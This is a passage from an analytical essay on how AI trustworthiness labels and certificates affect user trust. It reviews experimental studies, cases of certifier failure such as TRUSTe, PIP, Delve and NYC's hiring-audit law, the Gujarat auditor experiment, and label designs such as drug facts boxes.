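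Another possible explanation is a tipping point, where a mark sways people who are undecided but does little for those who already trust or distrust a system. In the Swiss study, the label added more trust for high-stakes uses, where average trust started near the middle of the scale (49), than for low-stakes uses, where it started at 67. This fits a tipping point, but it may only reflect that people who start higher have less room to rise. The label closed 18% of the gap between average trust and the maximum for high-stakes uses and 20% for low-stakes uses, which suggests that it was about equally persuasive in both cases.

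The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues is a slightly better test of whether there is a tipping point. Without a label, cognitive trust was 0.35 points lower for the hiring system than for the music system, but the label had almost exactly the same effect on both. This is evidence against a sharp tipping point, although trust in both systems started fairly near the middle of the scale, so one could still exist among people with very high or very low trust. For now, the issuer explanation fits the results better, and a tipping point is not needed to explain them.

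### How people judge products without a mark

Ratings of unlabelled products may show whether people assume that someone has vetted them. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a traffic-light label showing a low, intermediate or high degree of compliance with the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, and others had no label.

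Participants trusted products with better labels more and were willing to pay more for them. They rated unlabelled products about the same as products with the intermediate label. Pfeuffer considers this a bias because participants had no information to justify an intermediate rating, and argues that labels with several levels should be compulsory.

But an intermediate rating was a sensible guess in this experiment. A quarter of the products had no label, and the rest were divided equally among the three levels, so a missing label gave no reason to expect a product to be better or worse than average. The same guess would be a mistake in a market where companies choose whether to display a label, because those with poor results would leave it off. Pfeuffer notes that people may assume a product without a certificate hasn't been assessed yet. If most customers think this, the unravelling that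 economists predict will not happen.

The ratings are at most weak evidence that participants assumed the products had been vetted. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.54 for unlabelled fridges and 2.41 for unlabelled voice assistants, both below the midpoint. Participants would probably have rated these products higher if they had believed that an expert had checked them. Participants may have just been unsure.

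De Almeida and colleagues also tested whether a label on one product affects trust in another. People who had rated a labelled system gave an unlabelled one 3.92 out of 7 for cognitive trust, while people who had seen no labels gave it 4.21. The first group's intention to use the unlabelled system was also lower, by a similar amount. The unlabelled system's loss of cognitive trust was more than a third as large as the labelled system's gain.

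It is hard to say whether this loss was reasonable. Both groups knew that the system had no certificate, so neither had worse news about it. But only people who saw the label read how experts awarded it, and they may have concluded that a system without it had not passed a demanding test. Or the unlabelled system may have looked worse by comparison. In either case, a small company that cannot afford an audit could lose customers when its competitors get certified, even if its product is just as good.

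De Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted uncertified AI products less, whereas Viscusi's account of safety caps suggests that certificates might make people too trusting of uncertified products as well. However, the study measured attitudes, and people could distrust an uncertified chatbot a little more and still lose the habit of checking its answers.

A label may have less influence on how people see the company. In Pfeuffer's experiment, participants rated a brand about the same whether its product had a good label or a bad one. But the brands were invented, and participants saw each one with its label only once. A series of bad labels might well damage a real company's reputation.

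### Marks compared with performance

If certificates and approvals matter only because people lack better evidence, they should lose their influence once people know how well a system performs. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, tested a similar idea with 3,000 US adults. Participants imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a medical facility, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI would give an initial diagnosis. Participants saw six pairs of such visits and chose one from each. The researchers randomly varied the AI's performance, its training data, who had approved or certified it, and whether a clinician was present.

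| Feature of the visit | How often participants chose visits with it | How often they chose visits without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | 63% | – |
| AI about the same as a specialist | 56% | – |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | 50% | – |
| AI worse than a general practitioner | 31% | – |
| Clinician present | 59% | 41% |
| FDA approval | 56% | 44% |
| Mayo Clinic certification | 56% | 44% |
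| Local hospital certification | 54% | 46% |

*Calculated from the effects that Bracic and colleagues report, assuming that each version of a feature appeared equally often.*

Bracic and colleagues describe better-than-specialist performance as nearly three times as important as FDA approval, because it raised the chance that people chose a visit by 32.5 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for approval. But the 32.5 points measure the difference between an AI that is better than a specialist and one that is worse than a general practitioner, which is a large gap. Improving from a general practitioner's level to a specialist's added only 5.7 points, about half the effect of FDA approval. The ratio depends on which performance levels the researchers compare, so it cannot show that performance matters three times as much in general.

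The third view therefore seems too strong, at least for choices between medical AI systems, because approval affected participants' choices even though they were told how well each AI performed. They may have doubted what they were told and taken approval as confirmation. They may also have thought that approval covered other risks, such as misuse of their photographs. Patients seldom know how an AI compares with a specialist, so a mark could influence them more in real life, if they notice it.

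Participants gave certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous US hospital group, the same weight as FDA approval. The descriptions did not explain what either organization had examined. If a respected name can influence people as much as a regulator can, a private certifier could gain a lot of trust before anyone knows how strict it is.

Silence about training data had a different effect from a missing label in Pfeuffer's experiment. Participants preferred an AI trained on data representative of the US population to one with no information about its data. But they were no less willing to choose an AI trained on "a disproportionately white, male, and wealthy dataset" than one with no information. They may have assumed that a developer that does not describe its data has something to hide, as the theory of unravelling predicts. Many of them may also not have thought the skewed data would make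 the AI worse.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, found that approval could have about as much influence as accuracy. They showed 340 US patients pairs of information labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Four kinds of information each made patients 13% to 18% more likely to accept a device: regulatory approval, high accuracy, checks by a healthcare provider, and an explanation of how the AI improved on usual care. Labels without approval did not mention it, as would usually happen with a real product.

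Safety management influenced patients less than approval did. The labels differed in whether the device would have proactive audits or only reactive ones. This difference could matter a good deal to someone who will wear the watch for years, because software changes after approval.

### From stated trust to conduct

None of these results shows whether people would check less. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affected how people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it. A mark might likewise change one without the other.

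In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues showed patients one label at a time. The same four kinds of information reduced patients' doubts about the device, with odds ratios between 0.61 and 0.77. If half of patients had doubts without the information, these ratios would lower the share to between 38% and 44%. Critics of certification would expect people with fewer doubts to seek fewer second opinions. But favorable information about accuracy also reduced doubts, as it should, and patients who doubt an accurate device less are not necessarily relying on it too much.

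Participants in the simulated market could not see the AI's advice and decide whether to follow it, so that experiment could not test how people act on advice. RC Trust, a German research centre, lists the 2026 paper *Certified But Imperfect*, by Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer, in its website profile of the first author, *Portrait of Magdalena Wischnewski*. The study reportedly had 644 participants. Those with a certified system reportedly trusted it more and were less vigilant before they used it, but these differences faded with experience. They also reportedly made better use of correct advice and were more disappointed when the system performed badly.

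If those results are right, they give some support to both critics, who predict an early drop in vigilance, and supporters, who hope for better use of correct advice. But following correct advice more often only means a higher switching ratio, which a mark can produce by making people follow all advice more often, as in the invented example of ten health questions. To show that a certificate improves calibration, researchers would also have to find that people resist wrong advice at least as often as before.

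The early differences faded, which supports the third view. This is reassuring for a tool that someone uses every day, because any harm from the mark would be brief. It is less reassuring for someone who asks one serious question about medicines and never learns whether the answer was right.

The disappointment could be useful if it gave companies a reason not to certify bad products, but it could also go too far. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* warns that lowering people's trust in an AI may lead them to avoid it altogether. In the earlier calculation, a marked chatbot still has a 47% chance of being sound after one wrong answer, while the chance for a chatbot the user knew nothing about falls from 60% to 23%. The user should still prefer the marked one. Someone who trusts it less than the unknown one must have lost faith in the certifier too, which would be an overreaction to one error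 but reasonable after several.

### Real products, rare errors and long use

These experiments mostly used fictional products, which let researchers measure the effect of a mark without the influence of a famous name. Outside the laboratory, people usually see both. Many already have an opinion of ChatGPT or Gemini, and a certificate might add little to it. Participants could also hardly miss the label, because researchers showed it to them and often explained it, but on a real website it might be a small badge at the bottom of a page. Both differences suggest that marks would affect most users less than they affected participants.

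In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 418 people in the UK to each evaluate 15 cases with an AI that classifies skin lesions. They separated the effect of what participants expected beforehand from the effect of the performance they then saw. Researchers could adapt this design to study certificates by showing one to half the participants to set their expectations.

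But suppose the AI was wrong only 2% of the time, like the sound chatbots in the example. About 74% of participants would see no errors in their 15 cases. The whole experiment would produce around 125 wrong answers, or 63 in each half. Even if everyone would have been right without the AI, chance alone could easily make the two halves differ by up to 17 percentage points in how often they resisted wrong advice. A certificate could therefore make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice without the experiment detecting it. Researchers can avoid this by making the AI wrong much more often, but people would then soon learn to distrust it, whatever mark it had.

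Long use could weaken or strengthen a mark's influence. People who notice errors will probably come to rely on their own experience. But someone who asks 50 questions of a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time has a 36% chance of getting no wrong answers, and may take this as proof that the certifier was right and checking is a waste of time.

A chatbot company could test whether its certificate affects how often people check answers by showing it to a random half of its users for several months and recording how often each group opened the cited sources. To learn whether people had stopped checking the answers that most needed it, the company would also need experts to mark a sample of the answers as right or wrong.

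## Whether certificates go to the better products

A certificate can mislead even users who know what it covers, if worse products are more likely to have it. In the earlier table of certifiers, users were better off avoiding marked products when the mark went to 30% of sound products and 50% of unsound ones. At least one well-known privacy seal seems to have gone more often to worse products.

### Why weak products get certificates

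Certifiers usually earn their fees from the companies they examine. A certifier that fails a company may lose the renewal fees to a more lenient competitor. Strictness also has some commercial value, because buyers should ignore a mark that any company can get. But buyers can punish a lax certifier only if they find out that certified products are bad, and users of a health chatbot seldom learn which answers were wrong.

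Weak companies may also be the most eager to apply. Customers already trust a famous company with a good record, so a mark adds little, whereas an unknown company with a dubious product could gain a lot. Suppose that 60% of chatbots are sound, and that the developers of 10% of the sound chatbots and 30% of the unsound ones apply for a mark. If the certifier passes them all, only 33% of marked chatbots are sound. If it rejects half of the unsound applicants and none of the sound ones, the figure is 50%. It must reject two-thirds of the unsound applicants to reach 60%, the same share as among all chatbots.

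Even an honest certifier may prefer to reveal very little. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that, under fairly general conditions, a certifier without competitors earns most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. For example, take the four chatbots from earlier, which answer 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of drug questions correctly. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy users expect is worth £1,000 to a developer, and the certifier charges every developer the same fee. Users know the certifier's rule, so if only one chatbot lacked a certificate, they would assume it was the worst.

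| What the certifier reveals | Developers who pay | Highest fee they will pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Best three | £20,000 | £60,000 |
| Whether the score is at least 90% | Best two | £22,500 | £45,000 |
| Whether the score is at least 80% | Best three | £28,333 | £85,000 |
| Whether the score is at least 60% | All four | £21,250 | £85,000 |

If the certifier publishes exact scores, the developer of the 80% chatbot will pay only £20,000, because its score is 20 points above the worst. If the certifier reveals only whether a chatbot reached a pass mark of 80%, users expect 88% from any that pass, so the same developer will pay more to be grouped with better products. The certifier earns as much from a standard that every chatbot meets, although users then learn nothing. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure in Lizzeri's model, but it could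 also lead companies to shop around for the easiest test.

### A privacy seal on worse websites

In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared lists of certified sites with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites.

| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
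|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware, and it looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

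Judged by SiteAdvisor's tests, TRUSTe's seal was evidence against a site. The odds that a popular site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 overall but 17.5 to 1 among those with the seal. Sites with the seal still did significantly worse when Edelman allowed for popularity and compared only sites with forms and downloads. Such sites have more ways to fail the tests and might also be more likely to want a privacy seal, which could otherwise have explained the difference. About 95% of certified sites passed, so the absolute risk was small.

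SiteAdvisor, though, tested for adware and heavy emailing, which TRUSTe's rules did not limit. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of offers from its partners. Giving it an email address led to 485 messages a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may well have followed TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's result therefore partly reflects the seal's narrow scope, and people who took the seal as a general sign of honesty could be misled even when TRUSTe had applied its rules correctly.

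In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every certified site had needed to make changes first. These claims could be true and Edelman could still be right, because a certifier can reject some bad applicants and still certify a worse-than-average group. TRUSTe was less demanding after certification. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years and had not required any changes in response to 3,416 complaints. In 2014 it paid $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had not carried out promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases.

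BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. It had about three dozen privacy rules and required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected if they had been no better than other sites. This is thin evidence that its sites were better, because chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman estimated that those with the BBBOnLine seal did worse than others, though this difference was not statistically significant either. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later closed the privacy scheme to new ones.

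A seal that goes to worse sites should lose its value as users learn to ignore it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because users learn slowly, which let less scrupulous companies benefit from the good name its reputable first members had given it. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The last figure covers all members, not just popular sites.) But Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and assumed that sites had always behaved as they did later. If bad sites tended to close sooner, the early lists would look cleaner than they were.

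### Checking paperwork instead of breast implants

A certifier can also examine a company repeatedly without finding out what it sells. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. The implants had a CE mark, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, assessed PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but never inspected its business records or had implants tested. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

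PIP deceived its auditors, so even a more careful auditor might have missed the fraud. But comparing the amount of approved gel the company bought with the number of implants it sold would probably have raised questions.

Courts have disagreed about how much responsibility the certifier bore. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies then had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that a device might break the rules. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk medical devices without warning at least once every five years and to test samples.

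An AI developer could similarly have its best model examined and then give users a cheaper one under the same name. This should be easier to detect than PIP's fraud, because a certifier could open an ordinary account and test the chatbot that customers get.

### The Delve allegations

Certifiers may also fail to examine a company properly. In March 2026, an anonymous group of customers writing as DeepDelver alleged that this had happened with SOC 2 reports involving Delve, a US start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the start-up drafted auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers invented records of board meetings, and sent nearly all its customers to audit firms that approved its reports without real checks. The group also said that a customer could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any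 of the work.

Much of the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports had nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusion was word for word the same in all 259 Type 2 reports.

Delve denied the allegations, saying that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that it had only supplied standard templates. "We have never signed an audit report," the company said, according to Infinity Compliance (2026). Accorp, one of the accused audit firms, denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

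Templates could explain the similar wording, since auditors often use them and a mistake in a shared template would appear in every report. DeepDelver's allegation that someone wrote conclusions before the period under review had ended is more serious, because no template could explain that. To confirm it, investigators would need the drafts, their dates and the auditors' own records of their tests.

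The known consequences so far are mostly commercial. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve lost its place with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named three customers that were moving to competitors. Analytics Drift reported that no regulator or professional body had begun formal action by 4 April. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a later class action, whose claims would be allegations until a court ruled on them.

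The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose criteria SOC 2 auditors use, promised to act against members involved in the affair if they were found to be unlicensed, to have avoided peer review or to have done substandard work, according to Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. In peer review, accountants from other firms examine a sample of an auditor's work. In May 2026, the AICPA told peer reviewers that audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. It also warned them that looking at one audit is often not enough, and that they may need to compare about five if they see signs of trouble. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes this guidance without mentioning Delve.

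A copied SOC 2 report can look sound on its own, and a customer who asks a supplier for its report usually sees only that one. Peer review might catch the copying, but Lema AI points out that new audit firms can sell reports before their first review.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence that better incentives can make audits honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest to choose and pay their own auditors.

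The new system had four parts:

- Researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Other plants paid an average of 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

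At the end of the second year, engineers also rechecked some plants audited under the old system. For one air pollutant, soot and dust, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% just below it. In the rechecks, 59% exceeded the limit. Low audit prices suggest that some auditors had never taken the measurements.

| All pollutants, end of second year | Old system | New system |
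|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

*Calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.*

False reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to about 5% under the new system. Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the new one, so the fall was not just due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

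Duflo and colleagues also found that, six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. A few extreme readings account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

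Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but no random comparison tested that change alone. The changes probably also depend on each other. For example, assigning auditors at random would achieve little if plants could still bribe them and nobody rechecked the results.

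Honest reports also mattered to these plants because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Truthful audits of AI products would put less pressure on developers if they could get a bad result without losing customers or permission to sell.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use AI software to score or rank job candidates to have an independent auditor test it for bias each year. The law, *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), also requires employers to publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. *Null Compliance* calls the law the first of its kind in the world.

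The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for instance, women have an impact ratio of 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the auditor to check whether the software selects good candidates. Software that picked people at random would have nearly perfect ratios. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English. An audit under this law could miss that fault if the software judged everyone equally badly.

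The employer commissions the audit, as Langley explains in *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). The auditor cannot have helped develop the software or have a direct financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but can still hope for more work from the employer. The employer also largely decides whether the law applies, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit results for only 18. The students could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer might not use such software or might have concluded that its software was exempt.

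A review by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection rarely caught violations of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The department looked at 32 companies and identified one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, staff directed only three correctly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department agreed to most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises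 Improvements*.

The shortage of complaints is unsurprising because a rejected candidate seldom knows whether software made the decision and cannot see how it treated everyone else. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 and can accumulate for each day of unlawful use, so a year of violations could in principle cost an employer more than $500,000. But even fines that large give employers little reason to comply if the city misses most violations.

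### Who should choose and check AI auditors

Most audits of AI resemble Gujarat's old system, in that the company chooses and pays the auditor.

| Type of vetting | Who chooses and pays | Evidence available to the auditor | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audit | Employer or software vendor | Selection rates or scores by sex and ethnic group | The city, mainly after complaints |
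| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company | Documents, procedures and interviews | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited |
| SOC 2 report | The company | Records of security controls | Other accountants, through peer review |
| Notified body under the EU's AI Act | The provider | Documents, data and, as a last resort, the model | The national authority that designated it |
| European Commission evaluation | The Commission | Potentially source code and model weights | The EU's courts, if the developer appeals |

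A regulator could adapt the Gujarat system by charging developers a levy, assigning evaluators at random from a qualified list and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Rechecking a chatbot should be cheaper than rechecking a factory, since the second team could ask the same questions from its own office. But the developer would have to keep the same version available, or the two teams might test different products.

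Measurement would be harder for AI products. Engineers agree on how to measure soot, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a chatbot's medical advice was dangerous. Paying them to agree might discourage an evaluator from reporting a fault that others had overlooked. This is less of a problem for questions with clear answers, such as whether two drugs interact, so a regulator could start with those. Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators, who may be difficult to find for the most advanced models.

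Making certifiers liable for careless mistakes would give them another reason to be strict. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certificates, and Edelman suggests that certifiers should face negligence claims for their worst errors. The damages would have to be large to work. If a certifier earns £20,000 for passing a bad chatbot, and injured users prove their case only one time in 50, damages would have to exceed £1 million to outweigh the fee. Certifiers facing claims of that size might refuse small developers whose products are good but hard to assess. Random rechecks would probably deter carelessness with fewer drawbacks, because they can reveal a bad audit before anyone is hurt.

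## Which label designs correct mistaken beliefs

An honest certifier's label can still mislead people who misread it. A good label should correct people's beliefs about a product, which should lead them to check the answers that most need checking and catch more errors. Any of these steps can fail, so researchers need to measure beliefs, checking and errors caught separately. Most studies of label design have measured only beliefs, or beliefs and what people say they would choose.

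### Pass marks and grades

When certification is voluntary, users can infer little from a missing pass mark. The product may have failed the test, or its developer may never have applied, perhaps because of the cost. Suppose the earlier certifier, which passes 90% of sound health chatbots and 30% of unsound ones, operates in a market where 60% are sound and developers' decisions to apply are unrelated to the quality of their products.

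| Share of developers who apply | Chance a marked chatbot is sound | Chance an unmarked chatbot is sound |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 18% |
| Half | 82% | 49% |
| A tenth | 82% | 58% |

The mark is equally good evidence in every row, but a missing mark goes from a strong warning to almost no evidence. If half of developers apply, 17 chatbots in 100 fail the test, and only 18% of those are sound. Another 50 never take it, and 60% of those are sound. A user who sees no mark cannot tell which group a chatbot belongs to, but the certifier could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing which chatbots failed.

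Grades let users compare products that would all have earned a simple pass. But if grades are voluntary, a company can hide a poor one, so a missing grade is still ambiguous. If the law requires every product to display a grade, a missing one suggests that something is wrong. Making a label compulsory therefore probably does more to clarify what its absence means than adding grades does.

The format of a label can change trust even when the grade is the same. In an experiment with 102 people, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) found that people trusted products more when they saw a grade for data security and privacy as text instead of a graphic.

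A grade can also make deciding too easy. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. One participant liked that the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately". That is useful when choosing a household appliance, but someone who decides that fast may not ask whether the grade covers the risk they care about. The interviews gathered opinions and did not test understanding.

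### Drug facts boxes

The drug facts box is the best-tested way to state what a regulator found. It is a one-page table showing how often good and bad outcomes occurred with and without a drug. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of Abilify, an antipsychotic that some people with depression add to an antidepressant. Compared with a placebo, Abilify helped an extra 11% of patients and caused severe restlessness in an extra 21%. The company's advertisement gave neither figure.

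In one randomised trial, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Of those who also saw facts boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the standard information. The boxes had a larger effect on beliefs; Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of the people with boxes knew that the better drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the others. Schwartz and Woloshin declared their co-founding of a company, Informulary, as a conflict of interest.

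The standard advertisements contained no data on how well the drugs worked, so the trial could not show whether the table format helped people or just the facts in it. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) tested the format alone by giving 2,305 UK adults the same facts as either a table or text. The facts concerned antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older people. With the information still in front of them, people given the table answered 79.6% of questions correctly, and people given the text answered 69.7% correctly. But about the same share of each group would have recommended the treatment to a relative (63% with the table and 61% with the text).

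Together, the trials suggest that new facts can change choices, while a clearer layout mainly improves understanding. However, Brick and colleagues deliberately picked treatments with no clear best option, so better understanding gave people no reason to all shift toward the same choice.

People also forgot most of what they had read. About six weeks later, without the information in view, people who had seen the box got 29.8% of the questions right and the others got 27.7%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would have given a score of about 13%. A label that users see only when they sign up for a chatbot may have little effect on what they know a month later.

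A facts box can correct the belief that approval means a drug works. Readers of the box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, reproduced in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, can learn that the drug's two main trials, taken together, showed no meaningful benefit for memory, reasoning or daily functioning.

### Disclaimers on dietary supplements

US supplement makers can claim that a product supports some part of the body without showing the FDA that it works. They must add a disclaimer that the statement "has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease.

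Disclaimers on dietary supplements rarely change what people believe. Tufts Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarises a review of 11 studies, in which consumers mostly failed to notice the disclaimer or said it did not affect their view. Even after researchers showed them the disclaimer, many still thought the FDA had evaluated the product. According to MM+M, a trade publication, many people dismissed it as "a mandatory statement of liability protection".

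Because the wording addresses only the maker's statement, readers who accept it could still make another mistake and assume that the FDA had tested the pills for safety.

Labels also carry a more prominent claim that suggests the opposite of the disclaimer. *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied the claim on the label of an invented supplement called Viadin H. According to EMJ's *Supplement Labels Overstate Heart Health Benefits, Study Finds*, about 40% of people who saw a claim about the heart thought the supplement would reduce the risk of a heart attack. Only 20% to 23% of those who saw a claim about the brain held this belief, which no evidence supported.

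Americans may soon see the disclaimer less often. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), the FDA stopped enforcing a rule that the disclaimer must appear on every label panel that carries such a claim. Makers must still print it somewhere on the label and link each claim to it, for example with an asterisk. CRN, a supplement industry group, has petitioned for a permanent change.

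In *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, Green and Armstrong (2012) find no evidence that consumers benefit from mandatory disclaimers and argue that telling people to avoid something often backfires. That seems too pessimistic about short texts in general, because Schwartz and Woloshin's brief explanations improved people's choices between drugs. But those readers learned why a difference between two drugs mattered just before choosing one, whereas a supplement buyer reads the same sentence on every bottle.

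### AI facts labels and disclosed limits

Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, adapted the facts box to medical AI. They showed 18 US heart patients labels for two imaginary products, with screens on how each worked, how to use it, warnings, accuracy, limitations, doctors' recommendations and regulatory status. Most patients liked the labels, though one found them "too much reading".

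Yoo and colleagues interviewed patients but did not measure their beliefs or behaviour. Still, the interviews reveal two problems. Some patients seemed to stop thinking about a product once they read that it had FDA clearance, so the remaining screens of an eight-screen label would do little for them. Several also appreciated the candour of the limitations screen, and Yoo and colleagues concluded that admitting gaps can increase trust. That trust may be deserved, but people could check less if a list of limits mainly reassures them.

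The accuracy figure was also easy to misread. The label for a smartwatch that detects irregular heartbeats listed an accuracy of 84%, which was the share of the watch's alerts that were right. Several patients asked how often the watch missed a problem, but they had to press "read more" to get the figures they needed to work this out.

Ventura and colleagues tested the effect of disclosing an AI's limits with many more people, in a study of skin-lesion classification. Each of the 418 UK participants received one of five briefings before rating 15 of the AI's predictions. One group saw no examples. Others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. The researchers also randomly assigned each person one of five sets of cases, which differed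 in how well the AI performed.

People who learned about the distorted photographs rated individual predictions differently from people who saw no examples, and by some measures their ratings were better calibrated. Their trust in the system as a whole did not reliably differ. They also did not differ significantly from people who had seen one example of each kind, so the examples may have caused much of the effect.

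Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people experienced mattered more than the briefing. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the predictions and the AI's actual performance, while the briefing added about 3%. But this comparison exaggerates the role of experience, because the AI's performance differed between the sets. Suppose everyone had rated their trust at 70%. Their ratings would have been exactly right for a set where the AI was 70% accurate and 20 points too low for one where it was 90% accurate, even if they had noticed no difference between the sets. In the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the briefing another 5.4%.

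Participants also never saw the correct diagnoses, which may be why their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The study measured only their beliefs, and they had no opportunity to check a prediction or reject a wrong one.

### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

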